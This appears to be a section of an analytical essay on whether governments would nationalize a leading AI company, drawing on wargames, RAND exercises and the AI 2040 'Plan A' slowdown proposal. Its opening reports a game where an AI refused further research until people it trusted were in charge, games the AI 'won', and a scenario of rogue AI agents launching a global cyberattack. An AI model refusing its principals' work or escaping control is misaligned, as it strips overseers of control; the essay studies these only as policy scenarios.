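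Players have described other games online. In one, the Trump administration took over the leading company, and the AI refused to do more research until people it trusted were in charge. Another player compared two games. In the first, the American government was unusually capable and worried, players arranged an international pause, and humanity won easily. In the second, China was the capable and worried country, the other players acted as they expected real people to, and the AI won easily. The assumption about who governs the US, which the organizers made before play began, went a long way toward deciding the result.

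RAND, a research organization that often works for the US government, published more systematic results in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Participants played members of the National Security Council's top committee in six runs of one crisis. They first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and they saw chances to give companies access to sensitive or classified data. The President in AI 2027 does something similar in February 2027, when he leaves the company in private hands and helps it compete.

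The participants disagreed about how forceful the response should be. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed normal government procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. AI 2027's White House holds the first view until the fall of 2027. If the same officials did not hold that view, they might make different choices with the same information.

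RAND also simulated a crisis much more like the memo leak. *Infinite Potential*, its report on the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, covers four runs in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Participants finish by recommending a course of action to the President. The exercise therefore can't show whether he would accept the recommendation, which a forecast of nationalization depends on.

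RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* supports AI 2027's depiction of officials who can't check what a company tells them. In the exercises, governments relied on what the developer chose to share and couldn't judge the risk with confidence. International negotiations were too slow to help during the simulated crisis. The report suggests using public funding and purchasing as leverage to get more information, and OpenBrain's contract serves that purpose in AI 2027.

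An older game, Intelligence Rising, gives governments and companies separate teams. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a typical game has four teams, takes four to five hours and can end in very different ways. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) collects what facilitators learned from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. It is mainly meant to help decision-makers prepare, and doesn't estimate how likely each outcome is in the real world.

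There are too few of these games to estimate precisely how often officials would nationalize the leading company early. Even if they had done so in none of 25 independent games, the true rate in such games could still be as high as 11% at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.89 to the 25th power is about 0.05. The games also aren't independent, since the same team designed them and ran many of them.

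The games' design also limits what they can show. In Adler's game, AI improved at the pace AI 2027 forecasts, so players learned how people might respond to that pace but not whether it was realistic. A few players can't reproduce lawsuits, election campaigns or opposition from several hundred legislators. A player who commented on *thoughts on ai safety megagame design* wished the games responded more faithfully to creative strategies instead of depending on quick rulings by whoever was in charge. If a player tried to seize OpenBrain, the person running the game would have to decide in minutes how the courts and the company's employees would react.

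Games are better at revealing options that planners have missed. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says its center has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and others. An official who has rehearsed a takeover might be quicker to order one, which could make the results of past games less reliable.

### Could the forecast change the outcome?

Vice President JD Vance, who might someday make these decisions, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going and end up dominating the US.

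Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from this exchange. If Vance mainly remembered the race with China, the scenario may have strengthened the same fear that leads the President in the story to keep going. But he didn't dismiss a pause, though three months earlier in Paris he had mocked worries about safety. The scenario could push a vice president toward nationalizing OpenBrain before it loses control of its AI, or toward helping it win.

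There is little evidence that AI 2027 caused the policy changes of 2026. Platformer attributes them to Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities officials could test for themselves. The scenario may have helped officials see the implications of such a model sooner, but there is no way to know how they would have reacted without it.

Early government action wouldn't prove that AI 2027 misjudged government in April 2025. Its forecast of a late response could have been a fair description of where things were heading until officials read it and decided to act earlier.

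### A scenario in which the government acts

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026), the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence, is a scenario with the opposite kind of government from the one in *AI 2027*. The US and China act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The subtitle, "Plan A", marks the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, though the team considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. On a podcast published by Lawfare, Kokotajlo said that the scenario "just sort of assumes" that the government follows the team's advice.

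According to SmarterX's summary of an early part of the scenario, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, but the law changes little. AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election. The candidates back competing plans, including a slowdown verified with other countries and an American-led coalition against China.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the slowdown would work without either country trusting the other:

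- The US and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
- They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centers use. The team estimates that they could find 98.5%.
- They move the chips to data centers that both sides can inspect.
- They set a limit on how capable AI can become, and raise it at the same time in both countries.

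In the mid-2030s the US and China stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work on alignment. The team expects China to agree because it shares some of the same fears and is losing the race, so a guaranteed tie would be an improvement. Alexander says only the US is unusually wise in the story, while other countries behave as they normally would.

The companies stay private in this plan too. They keep training and selling AI, but under government limits and in monitored data centers. Tóth Csaba, a reader who commented on the announcement, thought this was the least believable part. He argued that if AI were the biggest issue of the 2028 election, candidates would compete to offer the simplest and most drastic solution, and taking over unpopular companies would beat every other proposal. He compared a takeover to Prohibition, which many lawmakers adopted against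 their own tastes, and thought the Defense Production Act already gave the President the legal authority for it.

He is probably right that a takeover would appeal to many voters by then, but the legal part of his argument is doubtful. The Act lost its requisition power in 1953, and Prohibition needed a constitutional amendment after decades of campaigning. A candidate who won in November 2028 on a promise to nationalize the companies would take office in January 2029, more than a year after superintelligence arrives in AI 2027's race ending.

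Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending a good plan even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, he has since changed his mind and now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing the US would slow China as well. If he is right, the President in AI 2027 could restrain OpenBrain in February 2027 without waiting for a treaty, and would give up less of the American lead than his advisers fear.
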